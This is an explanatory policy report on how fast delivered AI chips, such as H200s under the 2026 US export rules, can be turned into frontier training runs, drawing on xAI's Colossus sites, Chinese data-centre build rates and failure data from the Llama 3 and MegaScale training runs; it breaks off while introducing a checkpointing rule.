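# How fast a sudden inflow of AI chips can be turned into frontier training runs

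## From delivered chips to a finished model

Developers train large AI models on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips most developers want, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Some buyers have therefore been short of chips for years, and a policy change can bring them large numbers within a few months.

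It is easier to count the chips in a sudden inflow than to estimate how soon they could produce a frontier model, meaning one whose training compute is near the largest of its time. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the US rule of January 2026 would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million of Nvidia's H200 accelerators. With 100,000 H200s, the main training run alone would take roughly three months. The remaining time depends mostly on what the recipient had ready before the chips arrived.

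### The steps, and which of them can overlap

Delivery takes time because a large order arrives in batches. For chips under export control, the seller's government and the buyer's government can each hold back a batch, as happened with the H200 in 2026.

The chips usually come in servers of eight, which need a hall with electricity and cooling. *Estimation*, the methods page of the research institute Epoch AI, calculates the electricity needed by multiplying the chip's own power by 1.82, for the rest of the server, and by 1.08, for cooling and other losses in the building. An H200 draws up to 700 watts according to Nvidia, so each one needs about 1,380 watts at the site, and 100,000 of them need about 138 megawatts. Getting a hall built and powered can take a long time, so this step may delay a buyer taken by surprise more than any other. A buyer who expects the chips can start construction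 before they arrive and may lose no time.

Technicians then mount the servers in racks and wire them into a cluster, a set of accelerators joined by a fast network so they can share one job. The interconnect, meaning the links that carry data between chips, runs at 900 gigabytes a second per chip inside an H200 server. It is slower between servers, where data passes through layers of switches, and a bigger cluster needs more layers. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from an American think tank, puts servers at 71% of a training cluster's cost, the network between them at 19% and energy at 10%. A buyer who already has the servers therefore still needs network equipment costing about a quarter as much, from suppliers with their own waiting lists.

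Chips are energised once they are installed, powered and cooled, but a large job will probably not run on them yet. During training, chips usually exchange results after every small step, so one faulty chip or loose cable can slow or stop thousands of others. In a stage called bring-up, engineers test single servers, then small groups, then larger ones, and replace what fails. Bring-up has to follow installation, but engineers can test one section of the cluster while technicians are still wiring the next.

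How much work the software needs depends on which chips arrive. Most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform and libraries. A developer moving to a newer Nvidia chip keeps nearly all of that code and retunes it, while one switching to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt it to CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. In either case, the work can start early on a few sample or rented chips.

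Small trial runs can also start early. Developers train smaller versions of the planned model to choose its design, data mix and settings, then extrapolate the results to full size. Older chips are good enough for most of these trials, but some have to wait for the new cluster because certain faults appear only when many thousands of chips work together.

Pre-training comes next. It is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Preparation makes a failed run less likely but doesn't reduce the computation a successful run needs. Post-training then shapes the pre-trained model into a usable one. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores each attempt and adjusts the model. Post-training can start from an old model, so a developer can rehearse the methods on last year's model, or use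 the new chips to improve it and skip the new pre-training run. Testers can also examine saved copies of an unfinished model for abilities and hazards, but the last round of tests requires the final version and must finish before release.

The fixed sequence runs from delivery through installation, bring-up, pre-training and post-training to final testing. The recipient can finish the hall, the software and most of the trial runs before the first batch arrives. If the hall is powered and empty and the code works, the chips can go straight into racks, but without a hall they go into storage.

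### How much training the chips can do

For pre-training there is a formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The result is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it could do each second if nothing delayed it, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves on a real job.

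For training, the peak speed of an H200 is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half the 1,979 trillion that Nvidia (2023) lists. Nvidia's figure has the footnote "With sparsity", which means it assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Epoch AI notes that this trick matters only for running finished models.

Utilisation falls well below 100% because processors wait for data from memory, chips wait for data from other chips, and some calculations don't divide evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI collected figures of about 25% for GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to raise utilisation, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI's later methods page gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs.

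Take 100,000 H200s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 30% utilisation the same run yields 2.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it yields 3.8 × 10²⁶. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The same trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027, so a run of this size would stand out much less now than in 2024.

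An H200 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit at the same utilisation would get about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. But IFP reports that 8-bit training was still in early adoption in 2025 and that most models used 16-bit formats, so the lower, 16-bit figure is safer.

Because the formula is a product, a shortfall in one term has to be made up by an increase in another. If immature software holds the new cluster to 30% utilisation, the 90-day run takes 120 days. At the original utilisation, half the chips would take 180 days. With 10,000 chips the run would take 900 days, about two and a half years, and the result would hardly count as a frontier model by then.

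The number of chips in the formula is the number working on the job, which can be far below the number delivered. Suppose 50,000 of the 100,000 are powered and tested today, and the other 50,000 will be ready in 60 days. A developer who waits for all of them finishes on day 150, while one who starts today with half does the equivalent of 30 full-cluster days by day 60 and finishes on day 120. Starting early saves a month, provided that the job can take on new chips midway without losing much utilisation, which is hard to engineer.

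### Absorptive capacity

A recipient's absorptive capacity is the rate at which it can turn delivered chips into working training compute. The term comes from two literatures that predate AI chips.

In the 1950s, development economists used "absorptive capacity" for the amount of outside capital that a poor country could put to good use. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) traces the idea from a 1957 proposal by Max Millikan and Walt Rostow to allocate aid according to this capacity, to Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's 1961 estimates of capital needs. It distinguishes four meanings. Two of them, currency appreciation and the weakening of institutions, have no obvious counterpart for chips, but the other two fit well. One is the "pipeline" effect, a long lag between when donors commit money and when projects receive it, and its counterpart is chips in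 crates. The other is decreasing returns, where each further unit of aid achieves less. Its counterpart would be a cluster that grows faster than its engineers can keep it running well. *Absorptive Capacity* (Eckaus, 2018) defines the concept in this last sense, with the productivity of new investment falling as the rate of investment rises.

*Too much and too fast?* (Presbitero 2016) examines World Bank projects approved in 80 countries between 1970 and 2007. Projects undertaken while a country was rapidly scaling up public investment were less likely to succeed, but the difference was fairly small, especially in poor countries short of capital. The result doesn't transfer directly from roads and dams to computing clusters, but it is a reason not to assume that a sudden inflow of chips must mostly go to waste.

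Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, brought the term into the study of firms. They define it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially, which they say depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. One of their examples is that students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also argue that a firm that fails to invest in a field early may be shut out of it later.

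The economists' idea of a rate can be applied to how quickly a company puts new chips to use, and Cohen and Levinthal's work partly explains why that rate varies. Two companies with identical deliveries can be months apart because one has already run a cluster of 10,000 accelerators and the other has not. Even an experienced company, though, can't run its chips until it has a power line.

Delay also matters more for chips than for most capital goods. IFP estimates that developers have used recent chip generations for frontier training for about four years on average, and Nvidia's move to about one new generation a year will probably shorten that. A chip that sits in a warehouse for one of those four years loses a quarter of its useful time for frontier training.

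### The US export controls

The main changes, all made by the US government unless the entry names someone else, were these:

- October 2022: new rules restrict the A100 and the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips. Officials had told the company privately some weeks earlier, according to The Wire China. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains, it engineered to stay below the rules' limit of 600 gigabytes a second on links between chips.
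- October 2023: an update extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800, as Caixin Global (2025) records. Nvidia designs the much slower H20 to fit the new limits.
- April 2025: the Trump administration blocks the H20 as well. Three months later it promises licences for it, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.
- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, and on 13 January the Commerce Department replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
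- November 2026: a new rule covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries, and Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports.

Nvidia asked to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, but never got permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

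| Change | Chips affected | Left on sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 restricted | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 restricted; the limits also catch the H200 and Blackwell, released later | H20 |
| April 2025 | H20 blocked | None of these, until the promise of H20 licences in July |
| January 2026 | H200 opened to licences; Blackwell still barred | H20 and H200, by licence |
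| November 2026 | Nvidia halts its licensed shipments | H20 and H200 still allowed by licence, but Nvidia ships neither |

The type of chip matters as much as the number. By IFP's figures, an H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 does 1,979 trillion. If the same ratio holds for 16-bit work, 100,000 H20s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would produce about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the same assumption, it would take nearly 670,000 H20s to match 100,000 H200s.

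The sequence of rules also shaped which chips Chinese companies already own. A company that bought whatever was legal at the time may hold A800s, H800s and H20s, which have different speeds and kinds of link, and any H200s have to work alongside them. But all of these chips run CUDA, so engineers who trained models on H800s can carry most of their code and habits over to the H200.

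## xAI's Colossus: buildings, power and cooling

A buyer with working CUDA code and a large delivery of Nvidia chips still needs a building with enough power and cooling to run them. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, faced that problem in the spring of 2024. According to Epoch AI, xAI had tried to work with Oracle, a cloud company, on the computing for its next model, Grok 3, but then decided it would be faster to acquire the chips itself. It built a cluster for them in Memphis, Tennessee, and named it Colossus. No export rule had kept xAI from buying chips, but it installed 100,000 H100s at a site that had never held a computing cluster, so the case is a good test of how quickly the physical steps can be completed when money is hardly a constraint.

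### From factory to cluster

xAI took over a disused factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. Accounts differ on when work began. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an infrastructure newsletter, dates the purchase of the site to December 2023 and has xAI building for six months before the public announcement of 5 June 2024. TeslaMagz, a fan site, puts the decision to build in April 2024. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline drawn from satellite images, filings and company statements, construction starts on 24 April with a new road on the site.

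The 100,000 chips came online over the Labor Day weekend, which ended on 2 September. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," Musk wrote (Fortune, 2024). Counting back from 2 September puts the start at 3 May. The time was 131 days from the new road and about nine months from the purchase of the building. All of these are very fast, but the 122 days leave out the time spent finding and buying a suitable building.

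The chips were on site for only a small part of this time. NVIDIA (2024) says that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Musk announced the start of training on 22 July (post reproduced by Converge Digest), so if both refer to the same event, the first rack arrived around 3 July. Musk mentioned 100,000 H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only 25,000 were running on 11 August, drawing 35 megawatts, and that all 100,000 were running at the September launch, drawing 139 megawatts. The building has four halls of 25,000 chips each, so xAI was probably training in the first hall while technicians filled the others.

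According to *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025), engineers repeatedly hit mismatched firmware (the low-level software that starts a server) and bad cables while getting Colossus running, and occasionally a cosmic ray flipped a transistor.

xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, "in 92 days" according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. The same page counts 276 days from breaking ground in May 2024 to the full 200,000 in February 2025. The two building phases add up to only 214 days, so the count of 92 must begin about two months after the first phase ended. Measured from the first launch, the second 100,000 chips took 154 days, or about five months. The new chips were 50,000 more H100s and 50,000 H200s.

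### Power before the grid was ready

The factory's electricity supply was far too small. By the newsletter's account, the site had 8 megawatts, and on 9 July 2024 Memphis's city utility agreed to raise this to 50 and committed to 150 later. xAI built the substation itself in 97 days for $24 million, finishing in August. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies the city's grid, approved the 150 megawatts only on 7 November. By then the computers alone had needed up to 139 megawatts for two months.

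Gas turbines made up the shortfall. According to the newsletter, 35 were on site in August 2024. They need a gas supply and a permit, but a company can truck them in much faster than a utility can reinforce its lines.

xAI also installed Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers. Their job was less to supply energy than to steady it. Because the chips in a training job calculate and exchange results in step, the power draw of the whole building jumps and drops within milliseconds. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, an article that the server maker Supermicro sponsored, reports that these swings put enough stress on the installation that xAI's team placed the batteries in between as a buffer.

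The turbines drew objections because they burn gas in a city with poor air. Supercomputing researcher Glenn Lockwood notes that the Memphis region had exceeded federal air-quality standards for three years in a row before 2024 and was on course to do so again. Epoch AI cites a permit for gas turbines from July 2025, a year after training began and five months after Grok 3 was released. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, appealed against the permit. A permit dispute this late doesn't slow the first model, but it can threaten the power supply for the next one.

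### Grok 3's timeline

Grok 3 finished pre-training in early January 2025, according to an xAI post that Teslarati quotes, with more than ten times the training compute of Grok 2. xAI unveiled it in a livestream that Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) covered on 18 February. The delay looks different depending on where the count starts:

| Starting point | Date | To the end of pre-training | To release |
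|---|---|---|---|
| First visible construction | 24 April 2024 | 8½ months | 10 months |
| First rack (inferred) | about 3 July 2024 | 6 months | 7½ months |
| Training begins | 22 July 2024 | 5½ months | 7 months |
| 100,000 chips online | 2 September 2024 | 4 months | 5½ months |

xAI took about seven and a half months to go from the first chips to the model. It spent about two months filling the halls, while already training on part of the cluster. Pre-training on the full cluster took another four months, and post-training and testing took six weeks. xAI finished adding the second 100,000 chips only after pre-training had ended, so they can have contributed little to it, although the company could use them for later models such as Grok 4.

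Buntz cites a total of about 200 million chip-hours for Grok 3. The figure comes from Wikipedia and deserves some caution, but it is believable. Between 2 September and early January, 100,000 chips could have run for about 300 million chip-hours, and one model could plausibly have used two-thirds of that, with the rest going to trial runs, restarts and repairs. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, and at 40% utilisation, 200 million chip-hours on either give about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

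### What a hall needs

Each H200 draws 700 watts, so the eight in a server draw 5.6 kilowatts. Processors, memory, network cards and fans bring the server's total to about 10 kilowatts. A Colossus rack holds eight servers of H100s, which also draw 700 watts each, so the rack draws about 80 kilowatts. A hall of 25,000 chips has about 390 racks and needs about 32 megawatts, so four halls need 127 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus is slightly higher, at 139 megawatts, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip. It is the safer figure for planning because it describes a real site.

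This is IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment. The grid also has to supply pumps, chillers and the losses in transformers. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = power entering the site ÷ power reaching the computing equipment

Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.08 for cooling and other losses is a PUE, the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use, and is consistent with a very efficient building. But a grid connection has to cover the hottest hour of the year, when the chillers work hardest. For that hour, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Applied to the 139 megawatts of Colossus, these ratios give 167 and 195 megawatts. Both exceed the 150 megawatts that the Tennessee Valley Authority approved, so on these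 estimates the first 100,000 chips could still have needed turbines or batteries at peak hours after the approval. The average draw is lower, typically 60% to 80% of capacity according to Epoch AI, because some machines are idle or under repair.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, which is why Colossus uses liquid cooling. If air warms by 15 °C as it passes through an 80-kilowatt rack, removing the heat takes about 4.4 cubic metres of air per second, through a cabinet not much wider than a door. Water warming by the same amount would need to flow at about 1.3 litres per second, because water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. A buyer whose hall has only air cooling can put one or two servers in each rack instead of eight, but the same number of chips then fills several times as much floor space and needs much longer cables.

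Kennedy found that in Memphis, coolant flows through metal blocks on the chips and down to an exchanger at the bottom of each rack, which passes the heat to the building's water. Fans still cool the smaller parts. They push the warm air through a door at the back of the rack that works like a car radiator, so the rack adds almost no heat to the room. Outdoor chillers or cooling towers then have to remove the heat from the building's water.

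Changes to the cooling system can idle chips that are already installed. In September 2025 xAI began removing some of the chillers at Colossus and adding cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site's running capacity fell by about a fifth, from 340 megawatts to 268, for about seven weeks. By the same estimate, it recovered in November, when the new towers and a third substation were due to be in service.

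### How long the same steps usually take

Colossus is an exception, and Epoch AI treats it as one. Its table of lead times, meaning the time from the decision to obtain a resource until it can be used, runs from almost nothing for rented chips to half a decade for a new chip factory:

| What the developer has to obtain | Investment | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
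| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These are rough estimates. The table gives two to three years for a very large data centre, but the accompanying text gives one to three because builders can finish such a site one building at a time. As a general rule, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing stock adds about a year of lead time, but says the true figure could be much smaller.

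A sudden inflow removes only the half-year wait for purchased chips, the second line of the table. The time this saves depends on whether the data centre is ready. Suppose a developer orders chips and starts building a data centre on the same day. Normally, the chips arrive in month 6 and the hall opens between month 12 and month 24. If the chips arrive in month 1 instead, the hall opens no sooner, and the developer pays to store them for longer. If the hall is already built, with power and cooling, training can start about five months earlier.

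A finished but empty shell falls between these two cases. Epoch AI's build-speed data assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch delays the date until there is evidence of both. So a company with chips and an empty shell can expect to wait about five months. xAI's 19 days ran from the first rack to the start of training, in a hall that already had its pipes and cables.

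Epoch AI uses the same data to measure the time from land clearing to first power, and from first power to 1 gigawatt for the whole site. Its dates are the earliest that a permit or satellite image supports, so they can be off by weeks or months. In *AI data centers*, it summarizes the pattern for the largest sites as under two years from empty land to operation.

### Colossus 2 and the gigawatt sites

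xAI's second Memphis site has gone through all these stages within view of the satellites. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began on 28 February 2025, next to a building that was already there. The first cluster, about 110,000 chips of the Blackwell generation, was running by October 2025 with 239 megawatts of IT power. The site reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June. At a peak PUE of 1.4 the whole site would have passed 1 gigawatt between those last two dates. That makes about seven and a half months from cleared land to first power, and 13 to 16 months to a gigawatt.

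Some claims about both of Musk's sites have also described faster progress than satellite images show. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns the two data centres through its subsidiary SpaceXAI. According to *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, the company's 2026 share prospectus puts the time to bring Colossus 2 online at 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. Satellite images show that it took more than twice as long as 91 days from land clearing, so the prospectus must be counting from a later point. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but 3DTested reports that satellite images suggested the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling. In Epoch AI's timeline, it took roughly five more months to come close to a gigawatt of IT power.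 Anyone who dates the effect of a chip inflow from announcements would be early by about five months.

The power again came largely from turbines, this time just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there. In April 2026 the civil-rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running the turbines without permits. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, so one court ruling could stop the whole cluster.

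Other developers have caught up with xAI on size. In November 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking was New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 followed with 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About four in five of Epoch AI's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order at the top is uncertain. The trend is clearer. The record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

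The first Colossus has changed users, which supports the top line of the lead-time table. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of its capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips, for $1.25 billion a month. According to the announcement, Anthropic would get access within the month. A developer who can rent energised chips skips the buildings, the substations and the permit disputes, but at this scale somebody else must already have spent two years on that work and be willing to give up the capacity.

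### How fast China can add halls and power

TechRadar's *They can build a hospital in a weekend* reports a warning from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China builds data centres faster than the United States and has more energy to run them. Huang has a reason to stress Chinese strength because he wants permission to sell there, but his claim about energy is widely accepted. China adds more generating capacity every year than any other country. Its individual AI sites have a less impressive record so far.

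The best-documented one is the Huawei Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which houses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. The first building was running in June 2025, 20 months later, with 42 megawatts of IT power. The site reached 87 megawatts in May 2026 and 170 in August, and Epoch AI expects 351 in early 2028. Each building has taken about two years from the start of its shell to full operation. Colossus 2 took 15 and a half months from land clearing to reach more than five times Horinger's present power.

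This is not evidence of China's top construction speed, because Huawei has had a limited supply of chips and little reason to hurry to finish halls that would stand empty. One of the Horinger buildings was structurally complete in February 2025 apart from some cooling towers, but it started operating only in May 2026, 15 months later. Another was running within four months of a satellite image in which its structure was complete. The difference may be due to cooling equipment, chips or demand, but the cause can't be determined from satellite images. If it was chips, a sudden inflow could go first to unfinished buildings like the slower one.

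Larger sites are planned. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The campus has 221 megawatts of IT power and should reach 700 in the third quarter of 2027. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is planning a site of about 1 gigawatt in the same area that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan. If the VNET projection holds, a Chinese operator will add nearly 480 megawatts at one site in about a year, slower than Colossus 2 but in the range of the big American projects.

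Part of China's advantage in electricity goes into making up for less efficient chips. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed, and dividing IT power by that number gives the power cost of computing at each site:

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | H100 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 1.4 |
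| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Blackwell | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, October 2026 | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |

An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent and draws the same power as an H100. It therefore delivers more computing per watt than an Ascend chip but less than a Blackwell chip. The 221 megawatts at VNET's campus would run about 159,000 H200s if the racks and cooling could support them. Those chips would provide nearly a third more computing than Epoch AI estimates for the Ascend chips there now.

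An inflow on the scale of the January 2026 rule, a million H200s, would need about 1,390 megawatts of IT power, eight times what Horinger has, and between 1,670 and 1,950 megawatts at the grid connection. The whole planned expansion of VNET's campus would house about 345,000 of them. A buyer who had to start new halls for the remainder would wait about two years at Horinger's pace. At the pace of Colossus 2, it would still take more than half a year before the first of them ran. Inner Mongolia has room for campuses of this size, but Hong Kong, where H200s were held up in 2026, is short of power.

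## Llama 3 and MegaScale: networks and failures in large clusters

Once tens of thousands of chips have power and cooling, they still have to work together on a single training run. A frontier model is too big for one chip or server, so developers split it across many chips, which must exchange results every few seconds or faster. Meta and ByteDance have both described in detail how they ran one job on more than 10,000 chips, how often it stopped, and what they did about it.

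### Splitting one model across many chips

Developers split a training job in three main ways and usually combine them. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues combined all three to train a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 3,072 Nvidia chips, at 52% of the chips' peak speed (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021).

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. At the end of every step, the groups add up their gradients, which determine how each parameter changes, and all make the same update. This moves a lot of data, but only once per step.

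In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers. It passes its results to the next group and later receives corrections back. The groups exchange moderate amounts of data several times per training step.

In tensor parallelism, several chips split the arithmetic inside each layer. They exchange partial results in every layer, hundreds of times per step, and often can't continue until those results arrive.

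Meta used all three to train Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. According to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the eight chips in each server split the computation for each layer. Sixteen servers formed a pipeline, each handling about eight layers, and 128 pipelines processed different text in parallel (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). The most frequent traffic therefore stayed on the fast links inside a server. Nvidia slowed down these links in the H800, and DeepSeek later had to design its training around that limit.

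At the speed Meta reports, one step took about six seconds. Each chip held about 3.2 billion parameters and sent a four-byte gradient for each, so it had to send nearly 13 gigabytes per step. A 400-gigabit link can carry that in a quarter of a second. But the top level of Meta's network had only a seventh of the capacity of the levels below, so the transfer would take almost two seconds if all the gradients had to cross it at once. Meta avoided most of this delay by sending gradients while the chips were still computing.

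Distance also adds delay. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the network Meta later built for more than 100,000 chips, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack as to travel within one, 15 times as long to reach another zone of the same building, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Data parallelism is least slowed by such delays, so engineers use it for the longest distances.

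A step ends only when the last chip has finished, so the slowest chip or link sets the pace.

### Llama 3's 54 days

Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training. It had planned 47 of these, for maintenance or changes to settings and data, and the other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, the accelerators' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

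Some of the percentages Meta printed are wrong. It lists the 148 faulty accelerators as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. Correcting this raises the share of all accelerator faults from the printed 58.7% to 64%. Other papers have mistakenly counted every interruption as a hardware failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for Llama 3, which is the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones and the software bugs.

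Despite these stops, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene in a major way only three times. Software handled the other stops. It regularly saved copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, and restarted the job from the latest one.

Utilisation was 41% on 16,384 chips and 43% on 8,192, not counting lost time. Multiplying 41% by a useful-time share of 90% means the larger cluster delivered about 37% of its peak over calendar time.

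Meta had handled failures much worse a few years earlier, when it trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites over 40 interruptions in two weeks, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an estimate that failures took up 56% of the training time. On Llama 3, Meta lost less than 10% of the training time with more than 16 times as many chips, so experience can outweigh the difficulty of a larger cluster.

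### MegaScale and the faults that hide

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ByteDance built for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. ByteDance trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 A100-generation chips at 55.2% utilisation, compared with 41.2% on the same number of chips for Megatron-LM, the open-source software it started from. At these rates, training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

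Some of the gain came from changes to the model rather than better engineering of the cluster. In a smaller test on 256 chips, utilisation rose by 17.6 percentage points. Changes to the model's design contributed 5.6 points, sending data while the chips were computing contributed 6.2, and a training method that allows larger batches of text contributed 3.0. Utilisation fell as the job grew, from 59.1% on 3,072 chips to 55.2% on 12,288.

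During a production run that lasted several weeks, ByteDance restarted the job more than 100 times. Its software automatically found and fixed over 90% of the faults, taking less than ten minutes on average to detect a failure and run tests. The job then caught up with its earlier progress within 15 minutes, and over 90% of the run's time went into useful training.

The hardest faults to find slowed the job down without stopping it. For example, identical runs reached different speeds, but tests on single chips showed nothing unusual. The engineers found the cause only when they timed every machine during training and saw that about 0.5% were much slower than the rest. In a cluster of 12,288 chips, that is about eight servers. The scheduler picked servers at random, so a run's speed depended on whether it included one of the slow ones.

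Some other servers took about 10% longer than the rest for the same calculations, and removing them raised utilisation by about 0.7 points.

In another case, utilisation fell gradually during training, although the chips computed as fast as before. The engineers traced this to small timing differences in the software, caused partly by irregular clearing of unused memory. These differences made some chips start the gradient exchange later and later. Network links also "flapped", going down for a few seconds and then recovering. The standard software timed out before they recovered, so the team set a longer timeout. It traced the flapping to poor signal quality in network cards, cables and switches, and stricter checks on these parts made the problem tolerable.

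### What happens at 100,000 chips

For hardware of the same quality, failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, because a fault in any one chip can stop the job. Llama 3's training averaged one unexpected stop per 51,000 chip-hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every 30 minutes. For the network alone, *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that the first failure will probably come within half an hour if each link between a server and a switch lasts five years on average.

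Other jobs had quite different rates:

| Job | Chips | Interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2, by LLM360 | 480 | almost one a week | about 80,000 |
| OPT-175B, by Meta | 992 | over 40 in two weeks | about 8,000 |
| Llama 3, by Meta | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| A later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | about 83,000 |
| Meta's estimate for its largest jobs | 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 30,000 |

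The figure for K2, an open-source model, comes from *LLM360 K2* (2025) and counts hardware problems of any kind. The figures for the two larger Meta jobs come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) and are calculated assuming eight chips per server. The last column varies tenfold, so the failure rate depends on more than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta job on 1,024 chips that failed every 7.9 hours, again about 8,000 chip-hours per failure. The age of the hardware and the skill of the operators probably explain much of the difference.

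One failure every 18 minutes is more frequent than the 32,000-chip job would suggest. Scaled in proportion to 100,000 chips, that job's failure rate gives one every 50 minutes. A 100,000-chip cluster spans several buildings and has a larger network, which may explain part of the gap.

Developers limit the loss by saving checkpoints, but saving takes time as well. If they save too often, the chips keep pausing, and if they save too rarely, each failure wipes out more work. The Young-Daly rule, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006, gives the best compromise:

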